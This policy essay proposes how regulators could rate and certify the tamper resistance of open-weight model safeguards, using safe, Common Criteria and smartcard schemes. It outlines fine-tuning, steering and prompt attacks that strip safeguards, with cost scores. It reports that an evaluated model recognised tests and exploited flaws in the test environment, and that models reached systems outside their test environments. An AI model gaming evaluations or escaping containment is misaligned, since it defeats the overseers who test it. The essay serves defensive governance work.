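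A grade can rest on as few as two full attacks, one for each kind of access. That is far fewer than the forty random attacks considered earlier, but safe testers choose their attacks deliberately. They examine the safe and its technical drawings, may run exploratory tests, and then use the tools and plan they expect to give the lowest score. An adaptive attack on a model works the same way.

Each extra minute raises a safe's rating because it gives somebody more time to notice the attack. Nobody would notice a model file being fine-tuned on a private computer, so the formula's coefficient would be close to zero. That would leave only the basic value, which reflects the difficulty of getting the tools and knowing how to use them.

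Some burglary standards use a machine instead of human testers. Under EN 356, a mechanical axe strikes a pane of security glass 30 times for one class and 50 times for the next. Different laboratories usually get the same result, which is hard to achieve with human testers. But ESSA points out that a skilled burglar reacts to the product and can drill in ways a machine can't. Machine testing has not become common for complete products such as safes. Automated attack software such as *TamperBench* has similar strengths and weaknesses. It is good for comparing safeguards, but a laboratory deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release also needs human testers who can adapt to what they find.

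### Points for attacks on computer products

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), explains how to calculate attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. Evaluators give points for five factors and add them up:

- **Elapsed time:** from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months, including the time it takes to find the weakness.
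- **Expertise:** 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the product:** from 0 if public information is enough to 11 for secrets that only a few individuals know.
- **Window of opportunity:** from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or 100 copies of the product.
- **Equipment:** 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke and 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment.

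A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

The easiest successful attack determines the result. In one of the manual's examples, a developer claims that a product resists attackers with High potential, but an attack rated at 21 points succeeds. The product fails regardless of how well it resisted other attacks.

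Evaluators also report residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that only an attacker above the certified level could use. A product can therefore hold a valid certificate while its evaluators know of a way to break it.

Assigning points involves a good deal of judgement. Common Criteria states that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. In its worked example, an attacker would take about 42 hours on average to guess a four-digit code. The manual gives this attack 1 point, although its table seems to give 2, one for taking up to a week and one for needing easy access to a terminal.

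### Scoring a fine-tuning attack

The table scores two attacks under the manual's definitions. The first is the adapter training published in *TamperBench*, and the second is the easiest successful attack on a hypothetical model with a much more durable safeguard.

| Factor | Adapter training in *TamperBench* | Attack on a hypothetical durable model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to two months: 7 |
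| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **4 (Basic)** | **17 (Moderate)** |

A week is enough for two days of preparation and a search of 40 settings. The attacker has to understand fine-tuning but doesn't have to invent anything, and can download the software and rent the chips. An evaluator might reasonably count the chips as specialised equipment, but the total would then be 8, which is still Basic.

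An attack can score at most 57 points on this scale. Publishing a model's weights gives up the 10 points for opportunity and usually the 11 for knowledge. Keeping the training methods secret would earn points only if an attacker needed to know them.

A defence designed to resist tampering may score better at first. Suppose Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR took experts a month to develop. It would score 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 is just enough for Enhanced-Basic. Someone who follows their published paper needs less time and originality. If a proficient person could repeat the attack within a week, it would score 4, the same as removing ordinary refusals.

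### What a Moderate rating would require

The hypothetical model reaches Moderate, the middle of the five bands, only if its safeguard meets three conditions. An expert who has read all the published research must need more than two weeks to break it. The attack must also require more hardware than most people can easily get, so training an adapter on a single rented chip has to fail. Finally, no easier attack can produce the same result. If steering, rescaling or putting documents in the prompt did so for 9 points, the model would fall to Basic.

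Two months of full-time expert work at $100 an hour costs about $35,000. That is enough to keep an attacker with $10,000 out for three years if costs fall slowly, but far too little if they fall quickly.

A very large model trained on filtered data is probably the best candidate. Restoring its missing knowledge might require both a biologist to choose the training material and an engineer to run the training. The expertise score would then be 8 and the total 19, still within the Moderate band. However, a group that already has such a biologist needs the model's help less than most attackers do.

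The score could also fall from 17 to 5 without any change to the weights, if someone published a script that let a layman carry out the attack in a week. Common Criteria notes that other people may create and freely distribute attack tools that take little expertise to use. An AI agent that could do the expert's work would have much the same effect. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists agentic AI as a new topic for people who rate software attacks. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that works on standards for secure chips and devices.

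### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method adds the effort of finding an attack to the effort of carrying it out. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately, because the person who finds an attack may publish instructions for everyone else. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contains the scoring rules. Under these rules, evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats the attack on another card, using a step-by-step script from the first attacker.

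The evaluators then add the two scores. A card needs at least 16 points for the lowest rating, Basic, and at least 31 for High. The table shows how the same two attacks score under these rules, with points for time, expertise and equipment listed in that order. All other factors score zero.

| Attack | Finding it | Repeating it | Total | Total if repeating scores nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter training in *TamperBench* | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 12 (no rating) | 5 (no rating) |
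| Attack on the hypothetical model | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | 23 (Enhanced-Basic) | 13 (no rating) |

The last column is the relevant one for open weights. ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack if the first attacker has extracted a master key that all the cards share, because the attack script can include the key. A stripped copy of a model is very similar, because the second attacker can download it instead of repeating the fine-tuning.

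Under that rule, an open-weight model that could be attacked using only public information could never score more than 20 points, with at most 6 for the time needed to find the attack, 7 for the expertise and 7 for the equipment. A safeguard would be rated Basic even if breaking it took several experts more than four months and several kinds of bespoke equipment.

These bands were drawn up for smartcards, so "no rating" shouldn't be taken too literally for a language model. O'Donoghue warns that people already apply the method to products it was never meant for. The method concentrates on physical attacks, while connected devices mostly face remote ones. O'Donoghue adds that a unique key in each device limits the damage, since losing the key breaks only that device, but that an attack is catastrophic if it scales to other devices. Attacks on published weights always scale this way.

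The smartcard method also handles attacks with several parts badly. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone chip that combined four weaknesses. Finding each one was worth only 6 to 8 points, but the attacker needed all four. Common Criteria warns that combinations can also make a product *easier* to break, so several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together. In open-weight models, one example is fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt. A laboratory should therefore score the whole attack rather than each part separately.

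### Where the comparison breaks down

A safe only has to hold until someone comes, so 15 minutes of resistance is much more valuable in a building with an alarm and nearby guards than in an empty house. Published weights have no alarm or guards. Laboratories that test safes also have better information and more practice than most burglars. With model weights, the attacker has the advantage, because the three engineers in the invented rule have six weeks and an attacker may have years.

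Smartcard attackers can run out of cards. Some attacks destroy a card or work only occasionally, so ENISA gives points for the number of cards needed. If a manufacturer makes 20,000 cards, evaluators treat an attack as impractical if finding it takes 1,025 or more. Someone attacking a model can copy the file before each attempt, so they still have the model if the attempt fails.

This also limits what developers of safeguards can borrow from FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption. Of its four levels, level 2 adds visible evidence of tampering, level 3 requires stronger physical protection that can erase secret keys when someone opens the device, and level 4 adds protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Once a device erases its only copy of a key, a thief can't recover the key from it. SEAM is similarly designed to make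 harmful training ruin the model, but the attacker still has the original download and can try another method.

The biggest difference between smartcards and open weights is that cards can be replaced. ENISA compares two cases. In the first, each card has its own key and the operator deactivates a lost card within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. In the second, many cards share a key that stays valid after one card is lost, so an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Open weights resemble the second case. Even in that case, ENISA suggests a worst-case horizon of only three to five years, because by then the operator will normally have issued new cards and may have changed the shared keys. A developer who releases new weights can't make people stop using the old ones.

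Certificates can expire for the same reason. FIPS 140-3 validations normally last five years, after which government buyers can move to a product that has passed more recent tests.

An expired certificate for an open-weight model would not affect private copies, but hosting sites could stop offering the model, cloud companies could stop running it for customers, and the developer could no longer cite the old result when asking to release a similar model. These measures would mostly affect ordinary users and accidental harm. To limit deliberate misuse, a regulator has to decide before release whether it could accept people using the model without its safeguard after the certificate expires.

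### Features worth copying

Named classes of attacker are the easiest feature to transfer to AI models. A regulator learns much more from "resists an expert with a rented server for two months" than from "robust", and two laboratories can disagree about something specific. The classes would need new definitions. For example, the manual counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, but many people can now rent comparable computing power with a credit card. ENISA's price bands may be more useful. Equipment costing up to €10,000 counts as standard and anything above €200,000 as bespoke, although a rule for models would have to use rental prices.

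Fixed tool lists are also worth copying if they serve as a minimum. ENISA's catalogue describes attacks that evaluators must consider, but ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for new ones. The catalogue only outlines the attacks and leaves the details to the certification bodies. O'Donoghue's group, whose members must sign a non-disclosure agreement, is preparing a catalogue of hardware and software attacks. A similar arrangement could let experts from several organisations check that the undisclosed attacks proposed earlier are fair without publishing them.

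The amount of testing is also similar. ENISA suggests about three person-months to test a new chip at the highest level, while the invented rule's three engineers would spend a little over four. Smartcard evaluators can also give credit for an attack that would take longer than their own test, but only if they have measurements that show how the time increases. ENISA doesn't accept intuition or a lucky result as a reason. A developer who argued that a safeguard would be harder to break in a larger model should have to meet the same standard.

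The most important lesson may be that ratings need to be revised, because attacks improve after a standard is published. The 2012 edition of EN 1143-1 added a test in which laboratories set off explosive gas inside cash machines. ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings as computing power grows and tools get cheaper. It also lets certifiers set a date after which the work of inventing an attack no longer adds points to the attack's rating. The equivalent for models would be to stop counting the month experts spent attacking TAR once other people could use their method.

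These revisions are slow compared with the pace of AI. The next edition of the safe standard came out in 2019, and CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019) records that the latest review closed in December 2024. ESSA explains that standards which score each tool take longer to update because committees must compromise over subjective values. Common Criteria also phases out old editions gradually. According to atsec (2024), certifiers stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous edition in June 2024, but some can continue until the end of 2026. Outside researchers broke TAR within about a year of its publication, so an attack list for models would probably need updating several times a year.

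With these features, a certificate for an open-weight model might read as follows. The result is invented.

> This safeguard was tested in January 2027 against attack list 3, which includes fine-tuning, steering and documents in the prompt. Three experts with $50,000 of computing found no successful attack in six weeks. The safeguard is known to fail against full fine-tuning that costs about $400,000. This rating is valid for release decisions until July 2027.

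The third sentence is the equivalent of a residual vulnerability. A regulator would learn from it, before anyone decides whether to publish the weights, that a group with $1 million could already defeat the safeguard.

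## Should a rule set a test or prescribe a technique?

A certificate like that one records how a finished safeguard performed under attack. A regulator could instead tell developers which safeguard to build, or what work they must do before they decide to publish. For open-weight models, the three kinds of rule might read:

- **Performance rule:** a developer may publish the weights if the model's safeguards survive an attack budget of *B*.
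- **Technique rule:** a developer may publish the weights if it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.
- **Process rule:** a developer may publish the weights if it has planned for tampering, tested the model, documented the results and justified its decision in writing.

The three rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would satisfy the technique rule. Nobody has shown that they would satisfy a performance rule with an attack budget of $10,000, since the attacks they resisted cost about $200. Whether they passed the process rule would depend on how well the developer argued that $200 was enough.

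### The case for regulating the process

Legal scholars call the process rule "management-based regulation." Food processors in many countries work under such rules. Each company identifies where contamination could enter its production line, sets controls at those points and keeps records for inspectors.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend the same approach for AI. They think AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for fixed requirements, which would also hinder useful new designs. In a handbook chapter on generative AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025) add that a model with many uses creates many different risks. They also doubt the effectiveness of performance standards and of liability imposed after harm occurs.

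The argument from variety is weaker for a tamper-resistance rule than for AI in general. The rule covers only the decision to release model weights and a few kinds of harm. Language models from rival companies are much more alike than a medical scanner and a hiring program, and an attacker can fine-tune the language models with the same software. The argument from change is stronger, because attacks on safeguards improve faster than most legislatures can revise a statute.

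The image of a leash fits open weights badly, though, because a leash works only while somebody holds it. A regulator who supervises a hosted model can make the company change it after release, but nobody can recall published weights. A process rule for open weights therefore has to achieve nearly all its effect before release.

### Freedom to invent, at the price of a good test

Under a performance rule, developers can use any method that works. Glarou and Jaggi published their suppression method in late 2026. A 2025 rule requiring filtering would have given developers no reason to add suppression, but a performance rule would have given them one as soon as the method was published.

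A rule that sets a test is difficult to get right because the test can miss an attack that takes few resources. Developers can also learn to pass the test without making their models more tamper resistant, and they will try harder to do so as more money depends on passing.

Under a performance rule, developers also learn late whether they comply. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filtering didn't work, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A company that has just spent $50 million on training would be tempted to keep patching the safeguard and resubmitting it until it narrowly passed. Under a technique rule, an inspector could examine the filter before training began.

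### A named technique can be done badly

Technique rules have other practical advantages. A small developer knows what to do, and its competitors must meet the same requirement. Filtering takes little compute compared with training.

A rule that prescribes a technique may prescribe the wrong one. A regulator writing in early 2024 might well have picked an unlearning method such as RMU, which fine-tuning largely undoes. Developers would have had to keep using it despite this weakness, and could have pointed to their compliance if something went wrong.

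Filtering has a better record, but developers filter in very different ways. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their word search flagged, and their models stayed weak on hazardous biology. OpenAI removed only about half of several biology datasets for gpt-oss, with little effect. Casper and colleagues cite a second success, by Chen and colleagues, and suggest that results may depend on how developers implement the filter. That probably explains part of the difference, although gpt-oss is also a much larger model.

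Both developers could truthfully have told an inspector that they had filtered their data. To be useful, a rule that prescribes filtering would have to specify how well the filter must work. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 40 documents, and the filter has the same independent chance of catching each one.

| Share of hazardous documents the filter catches | Copies left, on average | Chance that at least one copy is left |
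|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 | Almost 100 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2 | 87 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.4 | 33 per cent |

A model may learn a fact only after training on it several times, so one leftover copy might be harmless, but twenty probably would not be. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a filter that misses one Korean document will tend to miss others.

A regulator could check the catch rate with a fairly small test, using 300 hazardous documents that experts had collected and the developer had never seen. If the filter caught them all, the regulator could say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than about 1 per cent of documents like those. The earlier example needed thousands of failed attacks to support a similar claim about a safeguard.

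At that point the technique rule has become a performance rule for the filter, and a good filter still doesn't guarantee a durable safeguard. According to Casper and colleagues, it's unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. A catch rate of 99 per cent might be enough for a model with 7 billion weights but too low for one with 700 billion. Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter had approved, since language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces. The inspector would also need the training records to confirm that the developer had filtered everything the model learned from.

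A firm that fine-tunes another company's model, such as Meta's Llama, can't go back and filter the original training data, so a rule that requires filtering would have to either block such releases or exempt them. An exemption makes sense if the unfiltered original is already public and the firm has added nothing dangerous, since blocking the new version would deny attackers very little.

### What developers have done voluntarily

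In October and November 2026, three Chinese developers announced that they had removed training data to limit their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Moonshot was first, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. A rule that covered only training text would miss the practice tasks, from which a model can learn to carry out a long attack. Moonshot also said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a relative performance goal, but the published account gives no tampering budget for it.

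Tencent followed with Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists three subjects that the company filtered out:

- exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw
- reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions by taking it apart
- penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

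Tencent called this part of "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". In its announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards, which document a model's testing, within days. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) reports that Tencent's safety staff had tested Hy4 and found no sign of a raised hacking risk and no substantial help with harmful biology experiments. But the account doesn't mention any attempt to teach the model what the filter had removed. Hy4 can still look for flaws in software and help repair them, so an attacker would only have to add the later steps, and plenty of exploit code is public. The model card for *Hy4 Preview* records that Tencent had also published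 an early version of the model. If the company trained that version without the filter, an attacker could start there.

The filter also hinders defenders, because two of Tencent's three excluded subjects are ordinary defensive work. Companies pay for penetration tests, and analysts reverse-engineer malicious software to find out what it does.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept data on finding and fixing software flaws and removed data meant to improve attack skills. Alibaba also added safety training for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

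Copying that division would be a mistake for an open-weight model. The evidence for filtering is strongest in biology and thin in cybersecurity, and attackers can remove ordinary safety training with a little fine-tuning. The division is less risky for Alibaba because it still controls access to the model.

Benchmark results add to the doubts about filtering for cybersecurity. Stan reports, from Alibaba's charts, that Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 59.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's filtering evidently left the model's general skills strong. gpt-oss was limited at hacking mainly by weak general skills, so a model without that weakness might need little extra training to become a capable attacker.

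These measures may not have been entirely voluntary. ChinaTechNews reports that China had just proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, so companies that publish weights worldwide had a legal reason to be careful. Still, the announcements show that large developers will accept data removal as a safeguard, though not how much tampering it survives.

### When a process rule lets a poor safeguard through

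DeepSeek's policy came close to a process rule. Besides the tiers described earlier, it included assessments during training, at deployment and at major updates. 观察者网 reports that if safety scores were lower than expected or fluctuated abnormally, the company would trace the cause and adjust its training data, training methods or detection systems.

This flexibility suits a field where nobody knows the best method. A developer can drop a safeguard when researchers break it, without waiting for a change in the law, and the regulator doesn't have to choose a value for *B*. The European code works in much the same way.

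Suppose a rule requires developers to plan for fine-tuning attacks, test their models, document the results and justify their decisions to release. A developer could record that a $40 attack restores a dangerous ability, argue that the risk is tolerable because few people would bother, and still comply. The rule would prevent that release only if the regulator could reject the justification.

A regulator with that power needs people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) urges agencies to build expertise in data science and to consider using machine-learning tools themselves. To check tamper resistance, a regulator could run software such as *TamperBench* on the model instead of relying on the developer's account of its own tests.

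The rule should also require the developer to record, at a minimum, every attack it tried, the total cost of the search and the cheapest attack that worked. After twenty releases, a regulator would know far more than anyone does now about how much it costs to break safeguards, which would help it write a performance rule later.

### A rule with a planned change

The most defensible rule at present would combine the three approaches and change in stages. For models above the capability threshold in biology, it would require filtering with a minimum catch rate and the process record. The regulator could still reject the developer's justification, so a filtered model would not automatically qualify for release.

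To avoid tying developers to one method, the rule could let them replace filtering with another safeguard that lasts at least as long when the same testers attack both. This comparison doesn't require as thorough a test as an absolute rating does, since some of the attacks the testers miss would have worked on both models. But rescaling the weights can reverse the ranking, so the testers would have to check for that.

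For cybersecurity, the evidence is too weak to justify mandatory filtering. A process rule with a compulsory worst-case fine-tuning test would be better for now.

The performance test should replace the filtering requirement once it meets three conditions. First, two laboratories working separately on the same ten models should agree on at least nine of them. Second, the test should fail models whose safeguards researchers have already broken within the budget, when the laboratory doesn't know which models those are. If it fails all of 20 such models, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that it would miss fewer than about 14 per cent of similar ones. Getting that figure below 5 per cent would take about 60 models, probably more than researchers could supply today. Third, safeguards that pass should survive a year of attacks within the same budget by outsiders who earn a reward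 for breaking them.

If the performance test took effect only once at least one safeguard could pass it, developers who preferred the filtering requirement would have a reason not to find such a safeguard.

The filtering requirement also needs an end date, because companies that have built their training around filtering will want to keep the requirement. It could lapse after two years unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence, or sooner if someone publishes an attack that restores the filtered knowledge for less than a stated sum.

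## Who could certify the result?

Under either kind of rule, somebody has to check that the developer has complied. For a process rule, the certifier has to read the developer's records critically. A performance rule is more demanding, because the certifier has to attack an unreleased model and be able to stop its release.

### What a certifier needs

A certifier for a performance rule needs:

- the weights before release, with the training code and a description of the safeguard
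- enough computing power to fine-tune the model many times
- hazardous test data, and somewhere secure to keep it
- people who are good at breaking safeguards
- independence from the developer
- authority to fail the model.

Most laboratories would find it hard to get enough computing power for the tests without risking the secrecy of the model or the attacks. Fully fine-tuning a model with 690 billion weights takes about 140 chips at once, and few laboratories own that many. A laboratory that rented them would have to put the developer's unreleased model on a third company's computers. If it used the developer's chips instead, the developer might be able to watch the attacks, including those the laboratory wants to keep secret.

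Security matters even more after a successful attack, because the laboratory holds a capable model with no working safeguard, probably stored near the documents used to retrain it. The laboratory should protect the model at least as well as the European code expects developers to protect their own weights, and it also has to keep the model away from the internet. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

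Certification would require few people. If 20 models a year each needed the invented rule's three engineers for six weeks, the work would total 360 engineer-weeks, or about eight full-time jobs. The harder part would be filling those jobs, since developers want to hire the same people.

None of the candidates meets every requirement today. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Candidate | Weights before release | Computing and attack skills | Independence from the developer | Authority to fail a model |
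|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Usually the best of any candidate | None | Yes, over its own release |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | Strong skills | Yes | None in law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the developer agrees | Some skills, small staff | Yes, but close to the White House | None in law |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access to models on the market | Would rely partly on outside experts | Yes | Yes, mostly after release |
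| Specialist testers | If the contract provides them | Strong skills, less computing | Depends on who pays | None unless a rule grants it |
| Accredited commercial auditors | If the scheme provides them | Strong on company controls, weaker on attacks | Depends on who pays | Whatever the scheme grants |

Hazardous data is missing from the table because its availability depends on the subject. Anyone can collect published biology papers, but a test using unpublished or classified material would probably have to take place in a government laboratory.

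### The developer, with outside reviewers

The developer would be the easiest certifier to equip, but it is also the hardest to trust because a failed test would block its own launch. Outside reviewers can reduce that problem. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes a review of the company's worst-case fine-tuning test by a small group of experts, including METR and SecureBio. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

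The reviewers assessed OpenAI's method, but OpenAI carried out the attacks itself. The reviewers could improve the test but had no power to fail the model. It was also a worst-case test, so even a perfect review would have shown little about durability.

DeepSeek's December policy would give outsiders something to check after a release decision. 程 reports that in each model card, the company would confirm that it had assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why the results supported release. This would make a careless decision more embarrassing, but an outsider who disagreed could do nothing about the released weights.

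### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most relevant experience. It worked on *Deep Ignorance* with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, so it has taken part in long fine-tuning attacks on a safeguard. AISI also considers adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release. But it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to withhold a model. Its part in *Deep Ignorance* also gives it a stake in data filtering. If AISI had to certify a filtered model, people who had not worked on filtering should lead the attack.

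The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

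Kratsios also attended the meeting at which six AI companies agreed to deadlines for their safety commitments. The same official would then both negotiate with developers and oversee the people who test their models. That wouldn't necessarily change a result, but it would give outsiders a reason to doubt a pass for a model the White House wanted released, or a failure for a foreign competitor. Publishing the evidence would help, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

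The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. But the Act does not make developers wait for approval before they publish, so the Office would have to intervene early to prevent a release.

The Office was also still deciding in 2026 what to expect of outside evaluators. It chose 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, to attend a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

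### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an example of a specialist evaluation paid for by the developer. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. But jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but they don't come with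 the downloaded weights.

Concordia AI's testers had access only through an API, so they could send prompts and read answers but couldn't change the weights. They tested how well the safeguards resisted clever prompts but not whether they would survive fine-tuning, so a good score would not have satisfied a tamper-resistance rule. The poor scores are more informative, because an attacker who can get past a safeguard with a prompt doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

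The evaluators also found that the model often seemed to recognise some standard tests, and that it sometimes searched for answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. A durability laboratory should check its logs for the same behaviour, because a tampered model might score too low if it recognised the test or too high if it found the answers.

Timing would be another problem for a release gate. If "0813" in the model's name means 13 August, the evaluation appeared more than three months after that version was ready.

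Concordia AI's other work also raises a question about its independence. It advises on AI safety and developed its open-weight framework with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models compared. DeepSeek's policy takes its red lines from another framework that Concordia AI helped write. There is no sign that any of this affected the results, and in a small field the people who write the standards are often the best able to test against them. A certification scheme would still have to decide which of these roles one organisation may combine.

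### The auditors in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed on 29 September. Mascellino describes the accord as having four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

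The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but their minimum standards for technical controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may have to agree to the job before knowing what it will check.

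Neither account of the accord specifies what access the auditors will have or mentions testing models against tampering. An auditor could satisfy the wording by confirming that a company monitors its models and fixes the problems it finds. Such monitoring and repair is valuable for a hosted model but does little for an open-weight one. The accord also doesn't bind the Chinese developers that publish many of the most capable open-weight models.

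Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. A firm might also agree to a narrow scope, issue a favourable report and let customers mistake it for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that careful firms need protection from competitors who do less work for less money.

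Commercial auditors would be better suited to the process rule in the previous section than to attacking models, because they are used to checking whether a company followed its procedures and kept complete records. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. One new service combines an established audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A similar partnership could certify open weights, with specialists running the attacks and auditors checking that the specialists reported all of them.

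### Private laboratories under a public scheme

Accreditation is one way to combine private expertise with public authority. A public body checks that a laboratory is competent and independent, the laboratory tests models, and the public body decides which models pass. FIPS 140-3, the American encryption standard, works much like this. Accredited private laboratories test the products, and US and Canadian agencies review the reports and issue the validations.

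For open-weight models, a scheme could work as follows:

1. The developer registers the model with the regulator and pays a fixed fee.
2. The regulator chooses an accredited laboratory that has done no other work for the developer in the past two years.
3. The laboratory carries out the test and sends the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.
4. The regulator decides whether the model passes and publishes the budget, the result and the cost of the cheapest successful attack.
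5. A second laboratory repeats one test in ten, chosen at random.

Registration has to come first. Otherwise a developer could privately try several laboratories and submit only the best report.

To become accredited, a laboratory should have to break safeguards that the regulator already knows to be weak, without being told which ones they are. If the regulator supplies ten weak models and requires the laboratory to break at least nine, a good laboratory that breaks 95 per cent of such safeguards would pass about 91 per cent of the time, and a mediocre one that breaks 80 per cent would pass about 38 per cent of the time. Doubling the test to 20 models, with at least 18 to be broken, would reduce the mediocre laboratory's chance to about 21 per cent and leave the good one's almost unchanged at 92 per cent.

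That exam would cost about $2.4 million for each laboratory if it used 20 full tests, since the invented rule allows $50,000 of computing and about $72,000 of wages per model. A regulator would probably have to use smaller models and shorter tests, and rely on the random repeats to catch laboratories that did worse on real work.

Secure premises, specialist data and administration might raise the ordinary fee from $122,000 to about $200,000. The fee for a very large model would have to be higher.

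The delay may matter more to developers than the fee. If contracts and a secure transfer take two weeks, the test six and the regulator's review four, the total is 12 weeks, which is between 40 and 70 per cent of the four-to-seven-month lag AISI estimated between closed and open-weight models. A failed first attempt would use up most of the rest. Queues could lengthen the delay, as developers of encryption products have sometimes waited more than a year for the government's review. The scheme would need a deadline for the regulator's decision, and enough reviewers to meet it while still checking each model properly.

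### Payment and liability

A laboratory that depends on developers for its income has a reason to keep them happy. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI reduced this problem by fixing the fee in advance and giving DeepSeek no veto. But a developer that dislikes one report can hire a different laboratory next time. Having the regulator choose the laboratory removes that pressure, although developers still pay.

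A fixed fee instead tempts a laboratory to give up early, because it then keeps more of the money. The random repeats help deter this, since a laboratory that tests five models a year would have about a 41 per cent chance of facing at least one. The regulator could also pay a bonus for a successful attack that another laboratory can reproduce.

Desai warns that the market will have gaps if smaller firms can't afford the process. The capability threshold would exempt most small developers, but a university or start-up could still produce a highly capable model. Larger developers could subsidise these cases. If 20 models a year cost $200,000 each to test and five came from small developers that paid $20,000 each, the other 15 developers would each pay $260,000. The extra $60,000 is modest for a company that spends tens of millions on training. Small firms that only adapt an approved model could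 use a shorter test, limited to what their changes might have weakened or added.

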